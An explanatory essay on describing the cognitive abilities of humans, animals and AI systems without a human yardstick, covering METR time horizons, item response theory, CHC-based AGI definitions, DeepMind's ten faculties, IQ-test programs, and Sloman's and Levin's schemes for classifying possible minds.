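# Describing the cognitive abilities of arbitrary machines and minds

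## What it means to describe a mind's abilities without reference to humans

A cognitive ability is a property that lets its owner do well across a range of information-processing tasks, such as remembering, planning or following speech. Psychologists have measured such abilities in people for more than a century, and researchers who study animal behaviour have applied many of the methods to apes, dogs and birds. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2017), in the *Preface* to *The Measure of All Minds*, notes that this work has used humans as the standard of comparison, and proposes to extend measurement to a "machine kingdom" that includes any interactive system, whether living, artificial or mixed. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had earlier spoken of a "space of possible minds". The difficulty is to describe what such minds can do in terms that don't implicitly assume a human.

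A researcher could give the same puzzle, finding the odd one out in a set of shapes, to a person, a crow, a language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives) and a learning program of perhaps fifty lines that tries moves at random and repeats the ones that worked. The person needs a sentence of instruction. The crow has to learn by trial and error that choosing the odd shape brings food. The language model needs the shapes as image data or as a description in words, and a good description may already contain part of the solution. The small program can do nothing until somebody decides what its input is. If the four scored 95, 75, 60 and 50 per cent, it would be hard to say what those scores have in common.

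Describing a mind's abilities without reference to humans is difficult even for animals. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* reports that crows, like people, find a deviant four-sided shape more easily when the other shapes are regular, though they score lower than people overall. Baboons in an earlier study did not show this pattern. But the baboons finished training once they reached 80 per cent correct, while the crows had to hold 75 per cent over five consecutive sessions, which may have taught them to look more carefully. The experimenters also gave the crows larger deviations to spot. The training and the pictures may therefore explain some of the difference between crows and baboons.

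### Performance and ability

Addition is a task, and 17 + 25 is an instance of it, called an item. Suppose a program gets two-digit sums right 90 per cent of the time and six-digit sums right 30 per cent of the time. On a test of 80 two-digit and 20 six-digit sums, its expected score is 78 per cent. Adding 100 more six-digit sums lowers the expected score to 54 per cent, even though the program has not changed.

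Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes an average score as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, M the set of items, p(μ) the weight of item μ, and E[R(π, μ)] the result to expect from the system on that item. In the addition example only p changed: six-digit sums went from a fifth of the weight to three fifths. Performance, in this sense, belongs jointly to the system and to whoever chose the items. Taking the worst result over all items would avoid the problem of the mix (it gives 30 per cent on both tests), but then a single impossible item sends every system to zero.

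An ability is supposed to be a property of the system alone. Hernández-Orallo calls tasks instruments and abilities constructs, meaning that people can observe results on tasks but have to infer abilities from them. An ability may also be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. The inference therefore has to draw on many tasks, and it is useful because it predicts the system's success on new items.

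One way to make the inference is to draw a characteristic curve instead of averaging. The curve plots one system's chance of success against the difficulty of the items. For the addition program, difficulty is the number of digits, and the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve through the two known points crosses 50 per cent at about 4.9 digits. Adding a hundred long sums makes the estimate of the curve more precise but doesn't lower the crossing point. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines a language model's ability as the level of demand at which its chance of success is one half, provided the item demands less of everything else. In one of the paper's examples, a plain average over 3,786 instances gives 62 per cent, but that figure alone doesn't show which instances the model fails.

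The digit count is a good unit for measuring arithmetic ability because it doesn't depend on how well people do arithmetic, but it can't measure the ability to solve mazes. Much of the difficulty in measuring arbitrary minds is finding a single unit that is also independent of human performance and works for every task.

A system can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Linguists and psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of treating every failure by a language model as a lack of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, in which the subject must keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't been trained to answer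 questions may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story than to the wrong one. The same work notes that human subjects often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. These objections are fair, but they need a limit, because an experimenter who blames the format for every failure can credit any system with any ability.

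### Three ways a measure can depend on humans

The list of abilities used to describe a machine may come from human psychology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) aims to measure AI systems across the range of human cognitive capabilities, and finds large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Psychologists developed these categories by studying people. The categories may suit a language model quite well, but "attention" may not refer to a single thing in a machine, and the list would omit any ability with no human counterpart.

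The tasks may also presuppose a human subject. An IQ test, for example, is designed for someone who can read the instructions. Hernández-Orallo raises a deeper problem, which is that researchers worked out what each item measures by giving it to people. People who choose between buttons more quickly tend to be more intelligent, but there is no reason to expect the same of computers. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It used separate routines for kinds of question they had seen beforehand, and they stressed that it was not intelligent. We can infer from a person's score of 96 that they can also find the way home and follow a conversation, but only because of what is already known about people.

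The unit of measurement can also depend on humans. An adult IQ of 130 means two standard deviations above the adult average, so if every adult improved equally, nobody's IQ would change. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* notes more generally that intelligence scores are relative to the human population rather than absolute. Test designers usually rate an item's difficulty this way too, by the percentage of people who fail it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) builds scales on this principle: nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in B⁵ at level 5, where B is fitted to human test results. It also argues that talk of "human-level" AI confuses how hard the problems are with who took the test, often people from Western, educated, rich countries. It proposes keeping a human reference but improving it, so that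 each level stands for a share of the whole human distribution.

A measure may depend on humans in one respect but not in others. A maze built for rats is not a human task, but reporting a rat's time in it as a multiple of the average student's time uses a human unit.

### Task length in human hours

The best-known human unit in current AI research is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The form of the curve is

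log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂ t

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects how good the system is and β how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2 to the power α/β. With α = 6 and β = 1 the horizon is 64 minutes, and on a task twice that long the system succeeds about 27 per cent of the time. The curve is a characteristic curve, with human time where the addition program had digits.

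*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. A horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

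The time a task takes humans is a useful measure because it applies to both debugging and data analysis and anyone can picture an afternoon's work, but it depends on which people are timed. The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average and came to each task without background, like a new hire. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the recorded human times were all off in the same direction by as much as individuals differ from one another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts at which people failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than the estimated number of hours.

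Human completion time becomes a less reliable unit as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite lacked a valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks more often have guessed times. For one model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Faisal, the human times in the newer suite are mostly estimates.

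Equal steps in human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian used data to estimate how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time, without assuming the form of the relationship, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The estimates also depend on the tasks and software used for testing. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 existing models, and each figure shifted somewhat, generally within the earlier margins of error.

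Nguyen and Fithian read the whole method as a case of item response theory, a body of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from a table of who passed what. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives a test-taker of ability a facing an item of difficulty b the chance

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

of success. With a = 2, an item of difficulty 1 gives a 73 per cent chance and an item of difficulty 3 gives 27 per cent. Only the gap between a and b matters: add ten to every ability and every difficulty and all the predictions stay the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero.

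On this reading, METR's method estimates ability and then converts the estimate into human hours, and the conversion can be left out. Nguyen and Fithian tried this with 26 AI systems and, after rescaling, got abilities almost identical to METR's published estimates. Their fit still used human times as a clue to which tasks are hard, so the result isn't wholly human-free, but it suggests that the hours do more to make the results easier to understand than to determine how the systems rank. The drawback is that difficulty now means difficulty for those 26 systems. The scale still depends on a reference population, now of machines instead of people, so it is no better suited to describing a crow.

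### Reasons for leaving humans out

Measuring AI ability in human hours is sensible for many purposes, despite its flaws, because hours are easy to grasp. A minister deciding on AI policy can do more with "a working week" than with an ability of 1.7. The case against human hours is partly that AI systems' abilities are so uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Semantic memory (general knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning of actions was among the weakest, as was object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight), which human infants acquire before they can talk. A single grade relative to humans averages over a profile that no human has, and METR expects time horizons across all economically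 valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR calls AI systems' uneven abilities "jagged", but the word is somewhat suspect because the systems are jagged relative to humans. On a scale designed around language models, people would look jagged too, with excellent manual dexterity and a working memory of a few items. Without a neutral scale, we can't say which profile is uneven, or whether the question makes sense.

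Some abilities are outside human experience. Weakly electric fish generate an electric field and locate objects by sensing distortions in it. A language model can take in the text of several novels at once and compare any two sentences. A tester working from a list of human abilities might classify the model's ability as memory or reading, but it may not behave like either.

Units based on human performance work poorly above the human range. They can show that a machine is ahead of people, but very little about how far ahead. If difficulty is the share of people who fail, then two problems that everybody fails get the same rating, even if one is much harder than the other. If difficulty is the time a person needs, a task that no person has finished has no measured difficulty. Machines passed people long ago in some areas. Hernández-Orallo dates superhuman calculation to the nineteenth century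 and superhuman chess to the 1990s.

### Abilities from data, tasks from rewards, difficulty from programs

Researchers can derive a list of abilities from test results instead of taking it from psychology. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few hidden variables. Suppose one hidden variable, a general factor, influences vocabulary, arithmetic and maze scores with strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their strengths, which is 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and mazes, and 0.42 for arithmetic and mazes. The analyst works backwards from the observed correlations to the strengths. The method doesn't require the test-takers to be human, but it does require them to differ, because factors describe variation within a population. A hundred identical copies of one program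 would yield no factors, whatever the program could do, and a different population may yield different factors.

The standard way to convey a task without human instructions is a loop. The agent, meaning any system that receives inputs and acts, gets an observation from its environment, takes an action, and then gets a new observation along with a number called the reward. The crow sees a picture, pecks and gets a grain of food, while the fifty-line program receives a number, makes a move and gets a +1. Hernández-Orallo notes that animal researchers have always worked roughly this way because they cannot explain the rules to their subjects. The loop does not solve the practical problem that a dolphin and a bonobo may need very different equipment for the same test. The method also depends on the agent wanting the reward, and a crow that has just eaten probably does not.

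For a unit, computer science offers program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K_U(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints them is likely to be much shorter than the list itself. The definition doesn't depend on human results, and it applies to anything that can be written as a string of symbols, including the rules of a task. A serious practical drawback is that no algorithm can compute K for every object, so it has to be approximated.

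The U in the formula is the reference machine, the universal computer on which one counts the bits. A fixed translation program lets U run anything written for another machine V, so for any x, K_U(x) can exceed K_V(x) by at most the length of the translator. That constant hardly matters for very long objects. But for a string of twenty bits, the translator may be several hundred bits long, and which of two short strings counts as simpler can depend on the machine. An engineer could even build a universal machine with a very short command that prints *Hamlet*, and *Hamlet* would count as simple on that machine. Most people would call that machine contrived, but the definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule it out, so someone has to choose the machine, and so far humans have made that choice.

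## Lists of human abilities applied to machines

The simplest way to describe what a machine can do is to test it on each of the abilities that psychologists have listed for people. Two large projects take this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Both deliberately use humans as the standard, so the results should help anyone who wants to compare a chatbot with a graduate, though it is less clear how well they describe the chatbot itself.

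### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

The list comes largely from factor analysis. People who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at other puzzles that involve finding a rule, so psychologists infer a narrow ability, induction. People who are good at induction tend to be good at deduction too, which suggests a broader ability, fluid reasoning. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and a general factor called g accounts for that.

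Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists, is the best-known hierarchy of this kind. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises it, the psychologist Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's three levels with Cattell and Horn's theory of fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge. McGrew's version has g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include short-term memory, visual processing, and reading and writing, as well as smell and touch.

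A hierarchy built this way records how people differ, so it has no factor for an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree. Object permanence is one example. All healthy adults have it, but it was among the weakest abilities of the AI systems that researchers assessed for workplace tasks.

### A definition of AGI in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. It uses humans as the standard because they are the only existing example of general intelligence, and it uses CHC theory to divide up their abilities because it considers the theory the best-validated account of the structure of human intelligence.

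"A Definition of AGI" leaves out six of McGrew's broad abilities because it aims to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. It rearranges the rest into ten domains worth ten points each. It splits McGrew's single ability of long-term storage and retrieval into two domains, so long-term memory counts for twice as much as reasoning. The paper then scores two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

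| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
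| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning came from full marks in deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and half marks in induction. It got no points for adapting to an unstated rule. The first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58 because its summary table listed five points for working memory, while the detailed table listed four.

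Ten of the 30 points separating the two models come from seeing and hearing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* also lists image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements, along with mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It is debatable whether image and audio support makes GPT-5 more intelligent or just lets it handle more kinds of data. A person born deaf and blind would lose most of the 20 points for vision and hearing, and few people would accept the resulting score as a measure of that person's general intelligence.

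The ten equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to a sensory and motor domain, so a program with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 per cent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a plain average because a high score in one domain can hide a zero in another. If we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores and took the tenth root, its total would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90 per cent while being unable to store any new memories.

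*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that AI researchers can't revise to suit their verdict. But testers still have to decide how to adapt each human test to a machine and how to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to reach different totals.

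A score of 100 means mastery of every dimension on the list, which a typical graduate would not have. Three of the points are for generating images and short videos. One example task is to produce a video of somebody typing on a keyboard, which most well-educated adults cannot do without a camera.

The scale also has a low ceiling for some abilities. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model could not score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics on this scale.

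In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both well out of date. The next month, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president suggested that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the dimensions researchers had put forward.

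The most debatable number in the table is the zero for long-term memory storage. A model that keeps nothing between conversations can still use yesterday's conversation if somebody puts the text back into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong working memory makes up for a missing long-term one. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. The prediction that it fails on such tasks is reasonable and testable. But if a model did manage them by rereading its notes, a zero for memory would be hard to justify, unless the aim is to measure whether it remembers the way people do.

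### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in March 2026, avoids this problem. It notes that "long-term memory" and "short-term memory" refer to mechanisms in the human brain that a machine may not share, so it asks how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever means. It treats every ability on its list the same way.

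The ten faculties come from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer modelling. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Because the list doesn't depend on differences between people, it can include abilities that all healthy adults share, such as object permanence, which is listed under problem solving.

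The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the system can't have learned the answers in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might beat 90 per cent of the sample at reasoning and 20 per cent at learning.

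This is more careful than scoring a model against an imagined well-educated adult, and the DeepMind team criticises earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. But its three profiles are of hypothetical systems. One is above the human median on all ten faculties, which the team describes as matching at least half of the sample. The standard is stricter than that description suggests, because probably well under half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024. It must be larger than that, since human abilities tend to go together.

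Giving humans and machines the same tools during a test can also create difficulties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends evaluating a whole system, including the software around the model, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. The paper leaves such cases to the designer of each test.

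Both projects need the argument from the single example to justify a human list. The argument shows that a mind with human abilities can be generally intelligent, but not that a mind needs those abilities. With only one example, nobody can tell which features matter and which are accidents of human biology. The DeepMind team accepts that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, but hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This can be tested, though the team says most of the work linking faculties to real-world performance remains to be done.

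### A short program that passed IQ tests

A human test may also measure something different when a machine takes it. The standard example is the program described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003), which averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests. It looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence", then checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, grew by a constant ratio or followed another common pattern. For word puzzles, it searched a list of about 25,000 words. One puzzle asks for two letters that complete "wi" and also begin a word ending in "nt". A program can find an answer such as "se", which gives "wise" and "sent", by trying one word after another.

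The program was a student project that took a quarter of a semester, and it had no routines for matrices, directions or odd-one-out questions. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. When it could not read a picture question with five options, they gave it a fifth of a point, the expected score from guessing.

The program's scores averaged 96 but ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests full of number patterns and badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. The gap between its best and worst results is about three and a half standard deviations on the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tests, several of which came from websites. But if the tests had measured the same thing in the program as they do in people, the scores should have been much closer together.

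The experiment undermines the assumption that a score means the same thing for every test-taker, though it is little evidence of how intelligent current language models are, since they are clearly not bundles of puzzle routines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), written after the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to put their systems through IQ tests, offers an explanation of why the same score can mean different things. Psychologists refined the tests for over a century to work on humans, and the tests leave out important elements of intelligence that almost all humans share. An examiner can assume that a person has those elements, but can't assume the same of a machine.

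Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that there is no standard population of machines. The notion of an "average machine" is meaningless because programmers can build almost any behaviour, including a program that solves the items people find hard and fails the ones they find easy. An item's difficulty for people is therefore a poor predictor of its difficulty for an arbitrary machine.

Relying on the items that correlate most strongly with g in humans does not reliably solve this problem. Arithmetic correlates only weakly with g, and machines are very good at it, but the 2003 program also did well at series completion, which correlates strongly with g. Conversely, reading distorted letters takes people almost no thought, but it defeated most machines at the time.

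Choosing only items that machines fail doesn't help either, because the result is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out, which tests whether the subject is human. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that examiners would have to replace the items year after year as machines improved. The same problem could affect the DeepMind protocol, which calls for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. The protocol also calls for tasks at the limits of human ability, but a system's profile will depend partly on the proportion of each kind that testers include.

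### The claim of a category error

Reddy (2025) argues in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that applying CHC theory to language models is a category error, like testing a radar's vision with an optician's chart.

Reddy marked 1,800 answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to questions on fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. One method, exact matching, gave a point only if an answer was identical to the expected one, while the other used a second language model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, although the models' results converted to respectable IQs of between 85 and 121.

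This comparison can't establish a category error, because both rules mark the same answers to the same questions. A low correlation between them shows that at least one rule is poor. A person who wrote "The capital of France is Paris" where the answer key has "Paris" would also lose the point under exact matching, and asking for one-word answers would probably remove much of the problem. Reddy reports no human sample, so the comparison can't show whether the two rules agree any better for people.

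The results look unreliable. Every model scored 100 per cent on acquired knowledge under exact matching, while the judge accepted only 25 to 62 per cent of the same answers. Any competent judge should accept an answer identical to the key, so a scoring fault seems much more likely than a real finding about the models. Reddy uses the Paris example to illustrate this result, but it shows the opposite pattern, with exact matching giving zero and the judge giving full marks. The abstract describes accuracy on acquired knowledge as close to zero in one sentence and perfect in the next.

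The IQs are also hard to explain. GPT-5 has a higher average than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under both marking rules, yet GPT-5's IQ is 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 121. Under the formula Reddy gives, GPT-5 should have the higher IQ if the same human mean and spread are used for both models. In the printed instructions, the judge awards 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.0 for an incorrect one, which is presumably a misprint. The list of nine models includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice.

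Reddy's conclusion could still be partly right. One of the arguments is that people's scores on different tests correlate because of shared brain resources and genes, whereas in language models any such correlation may come from the training data. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing many models, which Reddy doesn't attempt. The radar analogy supports a weaker claim than Reddy's. Although an optician's chart is useless for a radar, we can still compare how soon the radar and a human lookout detect an approaching aircraft. But we can't infer from the radar's success that it could also read a newspaper, as we might with the lookout.

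### Abilities that fit badly

Processing speed is a human category that transfers poorly to machines. People who react quickly tend to do better on intelligence tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their AGI score. Their tests include responding to a signal and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. But a model's speed depends heavily on the computer that runs it. Moving GPT-5 to faster chips could raise its score without enabling it to solve any new problems. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves speed off its list of faculties. It still treats speed as something to report alongside them, because an assistant that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

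Abilities that go together in people can also occur separately in a machine. Children learn letters before they write essays, but GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for recognising letters. The letter test includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-4 receives text in chunks that are often several letters long, so it can learn to use words well without reliable access to their spelling.

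The DeepMind team counts this direct intake of text as a separate form of perception and includes it on the list, even though people can read only with their eyes or fingertips. The team also names two other abilities that machines have and people lack: perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and producing images directly. It expects more to appear. A survey of research on humans is unlikely to reveal them, so someone has to notice each one in a machine and add it by hand.

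Neither list includes identifying the author of an unsigned paragraph. The DeepMind list includes recognising people by their voices but not by their prose. Humans can do this a little with writers they know well, and statisticians have used computers to attribute disputed texts since the 1960s. If a language model could pick the right author from thousands of candidates, a tester might classify the result as general knowledge, induction or reading, and each choice would suggest something different about what else the model can do. A human sample also wouldn't help much in grading the model if hardly anyone in the sample could name the author.

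The lists are of little use for describing minds that are neither human nor trained on human writing. Most of the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues require English, so a crow would score close to zero, as would a fifty-line program that learns by trial and error. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which belonged to the crow.

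## Sloman's and Levin's ways of dividing up possible minds

A crow and a fifty-line learning program get almost the same score on a set of tests based on human abilities, though they have very little in common. One response is to classify minds by kind before scoring them, as zoologists group animals by body plan. The two fullest attempts come from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who set out the task in 1984, and the biologist Michael Levin, who published a scheme in 2019 and extended it in 2022. Both schemes cover systems that could never take a human test.

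### Sloman's discontinuities

*The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) describes a space with many discontinuities, where one design has something that another lacks. Sloman rejects the idea that a single line separates minds from everything else, which is assumed in arguments about whether an insect or a computer "really" has a mind. Sloman also rejects the idea of a smooth scale running from thermostats up to people.

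A program for adding numbers shows what a discontinuity is. Suppose the program adds each column of digits but has no step for carrying. It gets 17 + 22 right but gives 32 for 17 + 25, and it scores about 24 per cent over all two-digit sums. With a carrying step, it scores 100 per cent and can add numbers of any length. The two versions differ by a single step, which a program either has or doesn't have, although the scores alone can suggest a large difference of degree.

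*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) summarises the two levels at which Sloman wanted to explore the space of possible minds. Researchers would survey what different minds can do and work out which virtual machines could explain those abilities. A virtual machine is running software, such as a chess program, that people can understand without knowing about the electronics underneath.

Some of Sloman's divisions concern how a system represents things. A thermostat registers only a quantity, while a person or a suitable program can also describe a structure, such as the grammar of a sentence or the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. Other divisions concern control, such as whether a system can store instructions and follow them later or only react to current stimuli, and whether it has a fixed set of programs or can reprogram itself.

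These divisions separate the fifty-line program from the crow better than a human test does, but a language model is harder to classify. It can analyse the grammar of a sentence, so its behaviour puts it with the systems that describe structures. But internally it consists of long lists of numbers that the computer multiplies and adds, which sounds more like an elaborate thermostat. Whether those numbers count as describing a structure depends on the level at which we describe the machine, and researchers can reasonably disagree about the right level.

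Classifying minds by behaviour can therefore give different results from classifying them by mechanism, and neither can replace the other. Sanghi and Dowe's program got nearly the same IQ score as an average person by a completely different method, so behaviour on a test doesn't reveal the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism doesn't always reveal the behaviour either. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, and every program as a number, so a computer could list all possible minds by counting upwards and checking which numbers are minds. But by Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check, which makes it feasible but will miss some minds. Even with a complete list, we would know almost nothing about what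 any of the minds could do.

Sloman later distinguished a space of designs from a space of requirements, or niches, that designs might meet. A design can suit one niche and fail in another, so comparing two designs usually means describing trade-offs rather than ranking them. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman proposes finding the major discontinuities by comparing the requirements and designs before and after each change. This is a sensible approach for software, where an engineer can add a component and see what happens. It is much harder to apply to a crow, because researchers can't read its program and have to guess from its behaviour whether it is following a stored plan.

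### Levin's cognitive light cone

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) classifies systems by the size of their goals. A goal here, as in control engineering, is a state that a system works to reach and restores after a disturbance. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, but a time lock set to open in a hundred years does not have a goal a century away, because it does nothing if the door jams.

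A system's cognitive boundary encloses the most distant events, in time and space, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. Levin draws it on a diagram with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space on the horizontal axis. The shape is called a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events a flash of light could reach.

Levin (2022) says in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that the cone doesn't represent how far a system can see or reach. For example, an astronomer can detect a galaxy with a telescope without having any plans for it. The same paper adds an "axis of persuadability", which orders systems by the methods that work best for changing their behaviour. A mechanical clock is at one end, because somebody has to rebuild it to change what it does. A simple self-regulating device, such as a thermostat, comes next, because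 somebody can just change its target. Many animals respond to rewards and punishments, and humans can change their plans in response to an argument.

Levin's 2019 diagram shows only living things, so the last row of this table applies the definitions to a new case, a language-model agent. This is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending messages.

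| System | How far ahead its goals reach | How far away they reach | Easiest way to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Seconds | Its immediate surroundings | Chemical signals |
| Dog | Less than two weeks | Its own neighbourhood | Training with rewards |
| Human | Decades or more | The whole planet, sometimes beyond | Giving reasons |
| Language-model agent | Minutes or centuries | One computer or the whole planet | Written instructions or reasons |

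The entries for the dog are less precise than they look. Levin writes in one place that nobody can get a dog to care about events two weeks or several miles away, and in another that a dog probably can't think about next month or the adjacent town. In the 2022 paper, a rat can't care about an adjacent town two months from now. These statements are compatible and probably true, but they are illustrations rather than measurements, so we can't use them to determine whether a dog's cone is larger than a rat's.

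The agent's row is harder to fill in. Suppose a charity asks an agent to help restore a forest by 2100, and the agent drafts a plan, writes to landowners and stops after forty minutes. Its goal could be the restored forest in 2100 or just the finished assignment. Its memory could go back to the start of the conversation or to the oldest text in its training data. The system could be the model, this one session, or a larger arrangement in which the charity restarts the agent every Monday with its notes from the previous week. Levin allows one physical system to contain several overlapping "selves", each with its own cone, so all of these answers may be right for different selves. But the agent has no definite place on the diagram until someone decides which self to plot. METR's time horizon doesn't help with that decision, because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how far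 ahead the system is aiming.

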